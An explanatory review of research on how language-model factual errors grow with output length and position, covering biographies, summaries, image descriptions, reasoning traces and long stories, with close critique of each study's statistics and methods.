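| 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0.78 |

The text scores 0.86, with its drift point after the third fact.

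Spataru and colleagues generated biographies of 500 people with the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) and got an average score of 0.78. They compared this with about 0.5, the score they expected from a text with no clear separation. That baseline is too low, because 0.5 is the average for a cut chosen in advance. The score uses the best cut available, and the best of nine cuts usually scores well above their average. Five correct and five incorrect facts can come in 252 orders, and the average score over all of them is 0.73. One in seven of these orders scores at least as high as the example above, so its 0.86 is weak evidence of drift.

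The problem persists in longer texts, because a cut near either end can still leave only one or two facts on one side. The Llama 2 biographies averaged about 44 facts, of which about 20 were correct. If the first fact in such a text is correct, cutting right after it gives a score of 1 on the left and 0.56 on the right, where 24 of the remaining 43 facts are incorrect, for an average of 0.78. If the facts were in random order, the first would be correct 45% of the time, and it would be correct more often in real biographies if they open with facts like "she was born". Setting $m$ above 1 excludes this cut, and Spataru and colleagues report that values up to 5 changed the scores only slightly.

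Their permutation test is better evidence. For each biography that scored 0.75 or more, they shuffled the labels of its facts 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version scored as high as the original. On average, this happened in fewer than 2% of shuffles. The appendix gives 0.02%, which is hard to reconcile with how easily random orders reach such scores. They conclude that drift was statistically significant in just over 40% of the biographies. The test did not cover the others, so the average score of 0.78 does not show that a typical biography drifts.

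Eight other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.76 and 0.79, although their precision ranged from 25% to 54%. Spataru and colleagues describe the permutation test only for the large Llama 2 model. The other scores are hard to interpret without shuffled texts for comparison.

When drift occurred, it began early. In 37% of the Llama 2 biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% opened with ten correct facts in a row. Drift points also tend to fall near the edges of randomly ordered texts, so the 37% somewhat overstates the pattern. Some of the later errors were plain repetition. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand correctly called her a former flight attendant, then wrongly called her a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World.

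### From 100 words to 500

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested how the requested length of a text affects its accuracy, which an early drift point does not show. The Singapore researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. According to BAFE, 94.5% of the facts were supported at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the supported share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

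The decline looks small because each figure covers the whole text, including the easy opening. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, 5.5% of the facts in the first 100 words lack support, compared with about 10.1% in the next 100 and 10.6% in the 300 after that. This calculation treats each longer biography as an extension of the shorter one, although GPT-4o wrote each from scratch. It shows drift, with the error rate nearly doubling after the first 100 words and then hardly changing.

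The total number of errors grows much faster than the error rate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) counted about 24 claims per biography in GPT-4o biographies averaging 96 words. At that density, a 100-word biography contains one or two unsupported claims and a 500-word biography contains about twelve. If the error rate stayed constant, the 500-word biography would contain about seven, so more than half of its errors come from length alone and the rest from the higher rate.

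### Three explanations

The Singapore researchers used biographies to test their three explanations for the decline: spreading errors, a long preceding text and facts exhaustion.

**Errors causing errors.** They wrote each biography as a series of 0s for supported facts and 1s for unsupported ones, and calculated how strongly each value correlates with the value $k$ places later:

$$r_k=\frac{d_1d_{1+k}+d_2d_{2+k}+\dots+d_{N-k}d_N}{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_N^2}$$

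Here $d_t$ is the value for fact $t$ minus the average for that biography, and $N$ is the number of facts. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between facts further apart. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was about 0.10 and for Llama-3.1-8B 0.18, again only between neighbours. Even these small values may exaggerate the effect, because neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence. For example, a sentence that gives someone the wrong birthday can produce two wrong facts, the day and the full date, without either causing the other.

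They also had GPT-4o write a biography, falsified its first sentence (Harrison Ford's birth date was changed from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943), and had the model continue from there. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the second it fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Over everything after the first sentence, it was slightly higher with the falsified opening, at 91.2% against 90.8%. However, the planted error was mild, because it changed only about one in seven of the opening facts and little in an actor's career depends on his exact birth date. A false profession or nationality would be more likely to cause later errors, as would a mistake in a calculation, where each step uses the previous result.

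The unaltered biographies also fit the calculation above, since their precision drops five points from the first sentence to the second and then barely changes.

One experiment tested whether a longer preceding text affects precision. GPT-4o wrote two sections in one response. The first covered the subject's early life in 100 to 500 words, and the second covered the career in about 200 words. The researchers scored only the career section. Its precision was 92.50% after the shortest opening and 92.26% after one of about 400 words. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision went from 92.49% to 92.79%. Because the career section stayed the same length, GPT-4o did not need more obscure facts to fill it, so the test isolates the effect of the preceding text. But a few hundred words is a tiny part of what GPT-4o can take in, and the result cannot be extended to documents hundreds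 of times as long.

**Running out of well-known facts.** Responses of 400 words always had higher precision when they covered two topics instead of one, by 2.25 to 2.86 points, which suggests that length alone does not explain the errors. In one comparison, the researchers requested 400 words about early life and, separately, 400 words about the career. They then requested 400-word responses that gave each topic 200 words, once in each order, so that both conditions had 800 words split equally between the topics. Precision was 88.27% when responses covered both topics and 86.02% when they covered one.

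The researchers name facts exhaustion as the primary cause of the decline, and it fits the results better than the other two explanations. It also explains the early drop, since a biography usually opens with the subject's profession, nationality and date of birth.

But the experiment did not measure GPT-4o's knowledge, and one published example suggests a cause other than a lack of it. At 100 words, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010. At 200 words, it wrote that he rose to the post in 2009, which the researchers mark as unsupported. The model had not run out of knowledge about this appointment, because it had given a different date in the shorter text. If the first date is right, the second is what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion. Asking GPT-4o about each unsupported detail separately would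 show how many errors are of this kind.

The checker could also account for part of the decline. Less well-known facts are harder both for a model to recall and for a web search to find, and BAFE counts a true statement as an error if neither Wikipedia nor Google supports it. The audit by Amatya and colleagues shows how common this is with VeriScore. BAFE's 89% agreement with the students is an average that may hide the same problem. If long biographies contain more true but poorly documented details, their measured precision will fall even if the share of false statements does not rise. Having people check the facts BAFE rejected at 100 and at 500 words would settle this. The students' 786 facts came from a separate sample and do not show agreement by length.

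### Evidence from newer models

The length experiment and most of the tests of causes used one August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Later studies of newer models vary length or position on other tasks, and they provide clearer evidence for the decline than for its explanation.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tested 16 small open models on sets of five questions, asked both together and separately. When the questions were asked together, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Almost every model was more accurate when it answered each question separately, so the models got some facts wrong in the longer answer that they could recall. Facts exhaustion cannot easily explain this, because the prompt fixed which five facts to give and the model could not save the obscure ones for last.

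In the same experiment, accuracy on the fifth question was 57% when the first four answers were right, while after three wrong answers in a row the next was right only 24% of the time. This gap could arise without errors causing further errors, because half of the 600 topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on familiar topics and 15% on obscure ones, with no answer affecting any other. Over the two groups together, its accuracy would be 60% after four right answers and 19% after three wrong ones, because a run of right answers is mostly a sign that the topic is familiar. The Singapore researchers' correlations avoid this problem because the formula subtracts each biography's average, which may be why they found so little propagation.

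Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used tasks with exactly one correct output, so they needed no fact-checker. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its complement (A with T, C with G). Models were more accurate early in their outputs than late.

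For the DNA task, the researchers also edited the model's earlier letters and had it write the next letter again. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be correct, even though the correct letter depends only on the input. The share of errors in the whole preceding output mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. When preceding outputs were equally accurate, longer ones still lowered the accuracy of the next letter by up to 43 percentage points, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters.

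Both causes that seemed weak in biographies matter on this task, where the model cannot run out of facts to report. The studies differ in subject and in how much text they corrupt, since one falsifies a single sentence and the other corrupts a large part of the output. Recalling facts about a person and keeping track of one's place in a repetitive sequence may also fail for different reasons. In both studies, most of the loss associated with length comes early.

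Results are less clear when the model answers from documents. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a test in which one model answered 50 questions from the same retrieved passages, with instructions to answer in one short sentence, at no specified length, or in detail. A GPT-5.1 judge rated the short answers as more faithful to the passages. After a statistical adjustment for length, the order reversed, with detailed answers scoring 0.824 and short ones 0.714. The adjusted scores are a poor measure of the effect of length because the instructions differed only in the length they requested, and the adjustment removes most of that difference.

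A longer answer does not have to be less precise. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a Qwen model answering a query at greater length and with fewer visible errors after further training. This is a single example, but the length effect applies to a model in a fixed state, so training that improves how well a model recalls facts or selects those it has high confidence in can raise both length and precision.

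### Stopping early

If most errors come after the first few facts, the obvious remedy is to stop there. Spataru and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with Llama 2. One ended the text as soon as the end-of-text token was among the model's five or ten most likely next tokens. Another had the model write three more biographies of the same person and measured how much each sentence disagreed with them. It ended the text when the disagreement rose more than 50% above the first sentence's. For comparison, they also cut each text at its true drift point, which requires knowing which facts are wrong.

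They tried reranking as well, in which the model writes five versions of each sentence and keeps the one that agrees best with the other biographies. The numbers of correct and incorrect facts below follow from the published averages:

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 19.6 | 24.3 | 44.6% |
| Stop at the true drift point | 8.2 | 1.8 | 81.7% |
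| Stop if the end marker is in the top five | 8.4 | 6.1 | 58.0% |
| Stop if the end marker is in the top ten | 3.8 | 1.6 | 70.3% |
| Stop when disagreement rises by 50% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 67.6% |
| Rerank, full length | 21.4 | 18.8 | 53.3% |
| Rerank, then stop at 50% | 11.5 | 5.6 | 67.2% |

Every method of stopping early loses a large share of the correct facts. Even a perfectly placed cut loses 58% of them, because many come after the drift point. Reranking at full length is the only method that adds correct facts while removing incorrect ones, though its precision is still barely above half. It also takes about ten times as much computation in the model, plus the computation needed to compare the sentences. Letting the model query a separate question-answering system gave almost no improvement.

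Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a false fact compares with the value of a true one. Stopping once disagreement has risen by 50% removes 20 incorrect facts and 10.5 correct ones from the average Llama 2 biography, so it is worthwhile if a false fact does more than about half as much harm as a true one does good. Most readers would agree that it does. For GPT-4o, by the calculation above, the text after the first 100 words contains about 8.5 supported facts for every unsupported one. Cutting it may make sense for medical advice, but for most other purposes a reader loses more than they gain.

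Precision alone also rewards saying almost nothing. One of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested produced a model that answered biography prompts with a very short sentence. It had the highest precision of all the models they compared, 37.4%, but it gave an average of 0.4 supported claims per biography, against 12.0 for the untrained model. Many researchers now combine precision with a measure of quantity. If $S$ of a text's $T$ claims are supported and $K$ is the number of correct claims expected, then

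$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The choice of $K$ is somewhat arbitrary. It is often the median number of claims in the texts being compared, and Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models could shift the score of identical texts by more than 0.1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids $K$ by reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately. Under either approach, a model can still pad its answer with true but irrelevant claims. In the experiments by Amatya and colleagues, about two fifths of the biographies contained such claims, except for those from the model that wrote almost nothing.

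A more recent method removes doubtful content wherever it appears. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained reasoning models to label each step of their reasoning trace as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps. To make the training examples, they scored every step with VeriScore and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers without the material from low-scoring steps. On biographies, this raised Qwen3-8B's $F_1$ score from 39.9 to 49.7 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48.2 to 61.1. Training the same models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong lowered the scores to 21.9 and 33.9, because declining to write a biography also discards the facts the model knows.

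Nobody outside the group appears to have replicated these results, and earlier methods did badly when others tried to replicate them. Amatya and colleagues retrained five of them on one Llama model, with smaller training budgets than the originals, and none substantially improved on the untrained model.

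## Summaries and image descriptions: where in the output the errors fall

A model that summarises a document does not have to recall facts, because every fact it needs is in the input. Facts exhaustion, which best fits the decline in biographies, therefore cannot explain errors in summaries in the same way. A model that describes a photograph does not have to recall facts either, but a photograph contains a limited number of objects, and the model may keep writing after it has named them all.

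### The last fifth of a summary

In 2025, researchers at Chung-Ang University in Seoul had models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They tested six models on Wikipedia articles, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, all small or old by current standards, and also tested Llama 3.1 8B on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. For each document they requested a standard summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one, with a target that rose from 200–250 words for the shortest documents to 1,600–2,000 for the longest. The models fell well short of the higher targets. With documents of 7,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 834 words when the prompt asked for at least 1,400.

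To check a summary, the researchers split each sentence into atomic facts. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, then scored how well the document supported each fact, from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged these scores to get the sentence's score. In a summary about the tennis player Sara Sorribes Tormo, the opening sentence, which gives her nationality, profession, and date and place of birth, scores 0.92. The last sentence, which praises her "unique blend of skill" and calls her an inspiration to other players, scores 0.47.

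The researchers then divided each summary into fifths. The table averages their scores for long summaries of Wikipedia articles over the eight document lengths, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 | **74.8** |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 81.4 | **77.1** |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.4 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 82.9 | **79.1** |
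| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.1 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 81.8 | **83.6** |

Three of these models' scores stay roughly level over the first four fifths of the output, then fall about five points in the last. Qwen appears to be an exception, but its last fifth also scored 4.5 points below the rest with a different checker, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. These scores are not error rates, but a model judge that counted errors found about 0.8 in each of the first four fifths of Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries and 1.7 in the last.

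The amount of text already written does not easily explain a sudden drop in score at the end. For documents of 7,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's standard summaries averaged 279 words. They scored 86 over the first four fifths and 81 in the last, which began at about word 220. The long summaries passed word 220 in their second fifth and scored 87 there, so reaching that point does not seem to lower the score unless the summary is about to end.

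Length also lowered the scores of whole summaries. Over all the Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries scored 79 and its standard ones 84. The researchers also conclude that the drop at the end is larger in longer summaries. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B support this, with an average drop of 1.7 points in standard summaries and 4.4 in long ones across the four kinds of document. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern on Wikipedia articles, with a drop of 7.5 points in standard summaries and 4.5 in long ones. The researchers left out summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which was common in long summaries of long documents, so the scores understate the faults in long summaries.

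The sentence about Sorribes Tormo suggests a simpler cause. Summaries tend to end with a general remark. The prompt also asked for an "accurate and engaging" text, which invites praise not found in any of the documents. Rescoring the summaries without their final sentences would show how much of the drop comes from such remarks.

### Does the source lose influence?

Another possible cause is attention. When a model computes a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which add up to 1. The summary's own words are also earlier tokens, so as the summary grows, this total is divided between the document and more and more of the summary.

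The Seoul researchers compared how much attention the first, middle and last sentences paid to each 100-token block of the document and summary. They propose that attention and decoding (the way a model chooses its tokens) both contribute to the errors at the end. Their attempts at a remedy test the idea more directly. They used Llama 3.1 8B, or a version of it trained to write long texts, on Wikipedia articles of 7,000 tokens:

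| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 64 |
| Summarise the document in pieces, then merge | 73 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 75 |
| Compute only some of the attention weights | 77 | 78 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
| Train the model to write long texts | 85 | 77 | 81 | 63 | 70 |
| Favour words that the document makes more likely | 79 | 82 | 77 | 81 | 64 |

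The last method strengthens the document's influence on each word. It raised the average over the first four fifths from 74 to 80 and left the last fifth at 64. If the ending scores lower because the document has lost influence, this method should have helped there most. Summarising in pieces almost removed the drop, perhaps because each piece is short or because merging rewrites the ending. Small differences in the table mean little, since the same model without a remedy dropped 10.3 points here but 6.5 in the main experiment at the same document length.

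In another test, the researchers switched off sliding-window attention, which lets a token attend only to recent text, in Qwen2.5 7B. The drop at the end grew by about three points on average in both standard and long summaries, although it didn't change at some document lengths. If distance from the document caused the late errors, limiting the model to recent text should have made them worse, not better.

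*Anchoring the Cache* (2026) supplies the best evidence that a model's own text can crowd out the source. It studied summaries written with a compressed KV cache, the store of information about earlier tokens that attention draws on. Compression saves memory, but it raised hallucination scores to as much as 3.36 times the baseline. Removing the model's own generated text from the cache used by the heads that retrieve information from the document lowered the score by an average of up to 5.48 points for Llama 3 8B. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of weights would be, but it applies to models whose record of the document has already been cut down.

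### Descriptions of photographs

In image descriptions, errors build up more gradually. Researchers usually test image descriptions on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Under the CHAIR measure, an object is hallucinated if the description mentions it but the labels do not include it. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) applied CHAIR to 1,500 descriptions by the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5. Of the objects mentioned in the first claim, 4.12% were hallucinated. The share rose to 6.81% in the second claim, 9.74% in the third and 17.92% from the fourth onwards. The descriptions averaged only 3.3 claims, so the last figure comes from the longer ones, which may also describe more crowded scenes.

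Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself causes this rise. They used 500 COCO photographs and three vision-language models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. Their position score is

$$\text{PoScore}=\frac{\text{position of the object in the response}}{\text{length of the response}},$$

so a chair named at the 80th token of a 100-token description scores 0.8. Under ordinary conditions, hallucinated objects tended to have high scores. The researchers then changed what the model had to work with in two ways. In one test they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area, and corrected the labels to match. In the other they added two sentences describing the photograph to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes moved hallucinations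 earlier in the response, and adding more sentences of description moved them earlier still.

Cropping the photograph makes errors appear earlier in the description, so the risk of error doesn't depend only on how much the model has written. One possible explanation is that the model first names the objects visible in the photograph, then fills the rest of a normal-length description with guesses. A cropped photograph has fewer objects to name, and a prompt that has already described the main ones leaves fewer to add, so in both cases the guesses start sooner. This resembles facts exhaustion, except that the model runs out of visible objects rather than knowledge.

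The cropping test gives clearer evidence than adding description to the prompt, which also lengthens the context, so context length could still explain the result. Neither test rules out every effect of length, because the model may run out of objects only after it has written for a while. The score is also relative to response length, so a hallucination at the same token scores lower in a longer response. Comparing absolute positions, or the error rate among all objects mentioned at each point, would avoid this problem.

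Zheng and colleagues attribute the guesses to two pressures. Completeness leads a model to fill out a description when it has run short of recognised objects, and coherence requires it to stay consistent with what it has written without repeating it. They found that hallucinated objects are not random. When they gave each model five different prompts for the same photograph, only about 30% of hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in just one response. The rest recurred across responses, as would happen if a model regularly added a refrigerator to its descriptions of a kitchen when the refrigerator was outside the frame.

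The researchers also used this to reduce errors. They had the model describe what might lie outside the frame, or continue a finished description with "There is also", and then made the objects it produced less likely in the real description. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions containing at least one hallucinated object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while the average length barely changed, from 100.8 to 100.0. Descriptions of nearly the same length can therefore contain different numbers of errors. The method helped two newer models, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, but less. For Qwen2-VL, the share of hallucinated objects fell from 6.6% to 5.6%.

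### Reasoning about an image for longer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight vision-language reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models from which developers had trained them. On five tests of perception, every reasoning model did worse than its base model. The difference could come from the extra training, the reasoning trace or both, so the researchers also varied the length of the trace in five models, in three ways:

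- they set a fixed limit on the number of reasoning tokens;
- they stopped the model partway and added the word "Wait" to make it continue;
- they steered its internal state towards longer or shorter traces.

To steer the model, they collected long and short traces and averaged the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer) over each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction $d$. They added $\alpha d$ to the hidden states during reasoning, with $\alpha$ between −0.15 and 0.15. Higher values of $\alpha$ produced longer traces.

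In all three cases, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the reasoning trace got longer. It peaked at longer traces for mathematical questions about images than for questions about what an image shows. An empty trace, which kept the format of reasoning without the content, lowered accuracy on both. So the results do not support the claim that each extra token of reasoning makes a model worse at perceiving images.

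The researchers summarise the two tasks in a score called RH-AUC. For each trace length they measure reasoning accuracy $R$ and perception accuracy $H$, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and sort the pairs by $R$. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC}=\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\frac{(R_{i+1}-R_i)(H_{i+1}+H_i)}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trace lengths. Suppose a model gives these results:

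| Trace length | Reasoning accuracy | Perception accuracy | $R$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 150 tokens | 46% | 62% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 300 tokens | 50% | 58% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 500 tokens | 48% | 54% | 0.8 | 0 |

The values of $H$, sorted by $R$, are 0.75, 1, 0 and 0.5, and the area is 0.525 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.675. A high score means perception stays near its best across the range of reasoning accuracy.

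The score loses much of the information in the results. Sorting by $R$ puts the 500-token result between the 150-token and 300-token results, so the curve no longer follows length. Rescaling, if done separately for each model, also hides the size of the change. If perception accuracy ranged from 14% to 94% with the same relative spacing, the example would still score 0.675. In the published results, Ocean-R1-3B scores 0.53 and ThinkLite-VL-7B scores 0.52, although ThinkLite is more accurate on both perception (63.3% against 52.8%) and reasoning (50.4% against 45.6%). Plotting the two accuracy curves against length is more useful for most purposes than reporting the single score.

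### Can attention weights establish a cause?

Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of perception to falling attention to the image. Their plots show that a reasoning model gives less weight to image tokens than its base model does, especially in the deeper layers, and more weight to the instructions. When they steered the model into a longer trace, attention to the image fell further. In one example, the model recognised a grey wall after a normal trace but got it wrong after a longer one.

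The longer traces in that comparison came from steering, which changes the hidden states at every layer. Models compute attention weights from hidden states, so steering could have reduced attention to the image directly, whatever the length of the trace. Part of the fall also comes from the added text itself. If a head spread its attention evenly over 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would get 83% of the weight. With 600 text tokens, it would get 45%. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has started to neglect the image.

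*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) also reports that attention to the image fades during long answers, and that hallucinations are markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image. But tokens late in an answer also describe less obvious objects, so low attention and hallucination could occur together without one causing the other.

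*NoLan* (2026) measured dependence on the image more directly, by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. The two sets of predictions became more alike further into the response, with exceptions that may come from words that do not name objects. Later words therefore depend less on the image, but they can still be correct, since a model can predict the end of a familiar phrase from the words before it.

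Several results count against low attention as a general explanation. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) found that total attention to the image was not statistically significantly lower in hallucinated outputs. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that attention often stays high as a hallucination begins, and describes a case where it peaked at the layer that produced the wrong token. Zheng and colleagues tested how well different measures distinguish hallucinated objects from real ones, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing. The share of attention on the image scored 44.9% for LLaVA-1.5, 57.3% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 64.3% for MiniGPT-4, while position in the response scored about 71% for all three. Since attention share predicts errors less well than position does, low attention is unlikely to be the main reason position matters.

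The location of a model's attention may matter more than the amount. Zheng and colleagues found that attention was concentrated on the relevant part of the photograph when the model named a real object, but scattered when it named a hallucinated one. The attention patterns for different hallucinated objects in a description also resembled each other. Comparing an object's pattern with that of an object the model had added after "There is also" identified hallucinations with scores of 76% to 82%, better than using the object's position in the description.

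Changing the attention weights and observing the output is a stronger test than any of these comparisons. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) did this and concluded that raising attention to the image strengthens its influence on the text. But a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) compares two explanations for models' tendency to answer "yes" to questions about images. If models give too little attention to the image, raising it should work best. If they waste attention on the system tokens, which come before the user's request, moving it to the image or to the user's text should work best. The paper argues for the second explanation. To test the effect of length, researchers would also need to hold attention to the image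 constant as a response grows and see whether the late errors disappear.

### Newer models

*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) later also found that multimodal reasoning models attend less to images than their base models do. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), with system and instruction tokens excluded, less than 0.04 of the final answer tokens' attention went to the image and most of the rest went to the reasoning trace.

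Evidence that reasoning harms perception is more mixed. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that slower reasoning models were more likely than faster chat models to invent details when an image was incomplete or misleading. But it compared different models, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. *ReactBench* (2026), a test of hallucination, found that having models write out their reasoning mostly lowered accuracy. Yet the version of Qwen3-VL 32B trained to reason scored 65.3, compared with 61.9 for the version without that training.

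Researchers have done less to follow up the experiments on position. The claim-by-claim rates published in October 2026 still come from LLaVA-1.5, and Zheng and colleagues ran their cropping and added-description tests only on models from 2023. They also reduced errors in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, which suggests that newer models make similar guesses but does not show where in the description those guesses fall.

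## Stories of ten thousand words: contradictions with the model's own text

Unlike a summary or an image description, a story has little to be checked against except the prompt and its own earlier text. A new character's eyes can be blue or emerald, but if they are blue in chapter one, describing them as emerald later is an error.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors with ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They took stories from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn each into a prompt. Of the prompts, 751 give only a premise, 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 give a beginning and an end to connect. One asks for a story about a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska who meets a bull moose on a late-night delivery.

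The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | rules of the world, social norms, geography |
| Facts and details | appearance, names, quantities |
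| Narrative and style | perspective, tone, style |

Not all of these are contradictions. An abandoned plot element is an omission, and a sudden change of tone breaks a constraint without making any statement false.

### How the checker works

The checker, also o4-mini, first searches the story for passages that might conflict, using a separate prompt for each category. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. Finally, it records both quotations, their positions and a reason for each contradiction.

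The published examples are not all clear contradictions. The checker correctly flagged a man whose blue eyes later become emerald. It also flagged a narrator who started hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has been doing it for about six years. Those statements are consistent if he is speaking in 1996. In another story, the narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and describes a night when it was full of life. The checker flagged this as an error, but it reads like a flashback.

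Li, Guo and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories that a Qwen model had generated with 1,000 planted errors, and gave the same stories to two professional web novelists. The checker made 622 reports, of which 550 matched planted errors, so its precision was 88% and it found 55% of the errors. The novelists found about 14% on average. But they earned $1 a story and finished all 200 within two days, at least 50 a day each, so their score is a poor guide to what careful readers would find. The researchers did not measure how often people agree with the checker's verdicts.

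The checker's other 72 reports average 0.36 per story. Some may be real errors that nobody planted. But the checker reported only 0.37 errors per story, on average, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so false alarms could make up a large part of the results.

### Two measures

Consistency Error Density (CED) is the number of errors per 10,000 words. For a story with $e$ errors and $w$ words,

$$\text{CED}=\frac{e}{w/10{,}000}.$$

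A model's CED is the average over its stories. Group Relative Rank (GRR) compares models on the same prompt. It gives each story a quality score,

$$Q=\frac{w}{1+e},$$

ranks the models by $Q$ and averages each model's ranks over all prompts. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose one model answers a prompt with 9,000 words and two errors, and another with 2,000 words and none. Their error densities are 2/0.9 = 2.2 and 0 per 10,000 words, so the second model does better. Their quality scores are 9,000/3 = 3,000 and 2,000/1 = 2,000, so the first model ranks higher. GRR is meant to stop models from looking consistent by writing very little, but it rewards length too much. For a story without errors, $Q$ equals the word count, and at least nine in ten of GPT-5's stories had no reported errors.

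| System | Average words | Errors per story | CED | GRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 3.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 4.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 | 6.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 | 10.89 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 17.59 |
| DOME (an agent system with a story memory) | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 | 6.94 |
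| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 | 18.07 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, although GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had almost the same error density, so their ranks differ mostly because their stories differ in length. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

"Facts and details" was the largest category of error for 15 of the 21 systems in the main results, and "timeline and plot" was the largest for the other six. Most systems had a higher error density when the prompt gave only a premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a density of 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening.

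### Where the contradictions fall

Li, Guo and colleagues published average positions for seven subtypes, labelling one passage in each pair as the fact and the other as the contradiction. The passage labelled as the contradiction sometimes comes first, so the table below uses their averages to work out where the earlier and later passages fall, as a percentage of the story's length:

| Subtype | Earlier passage | Later passage | Distance |
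|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 14.3% | 45.3% | 31.0% |
| Dates | 20.9% | 50.6% | 29.7% |
| Characters' memories | 17.3% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Quantities | 20.1% | 43.9% | 23.8% |
| Rules of the world | 19.9% | 43.3% | 23.4% |
| Names | 16.4% | 39.7% | 23.3% |
| Perspective | 10.6% | 15.3% | 4.7% |

In a 9,000-word story, a distance of 30% is 2,700 words. Perspective errors span much less text, typically switching between "I" and "he" within a few paragraphs.

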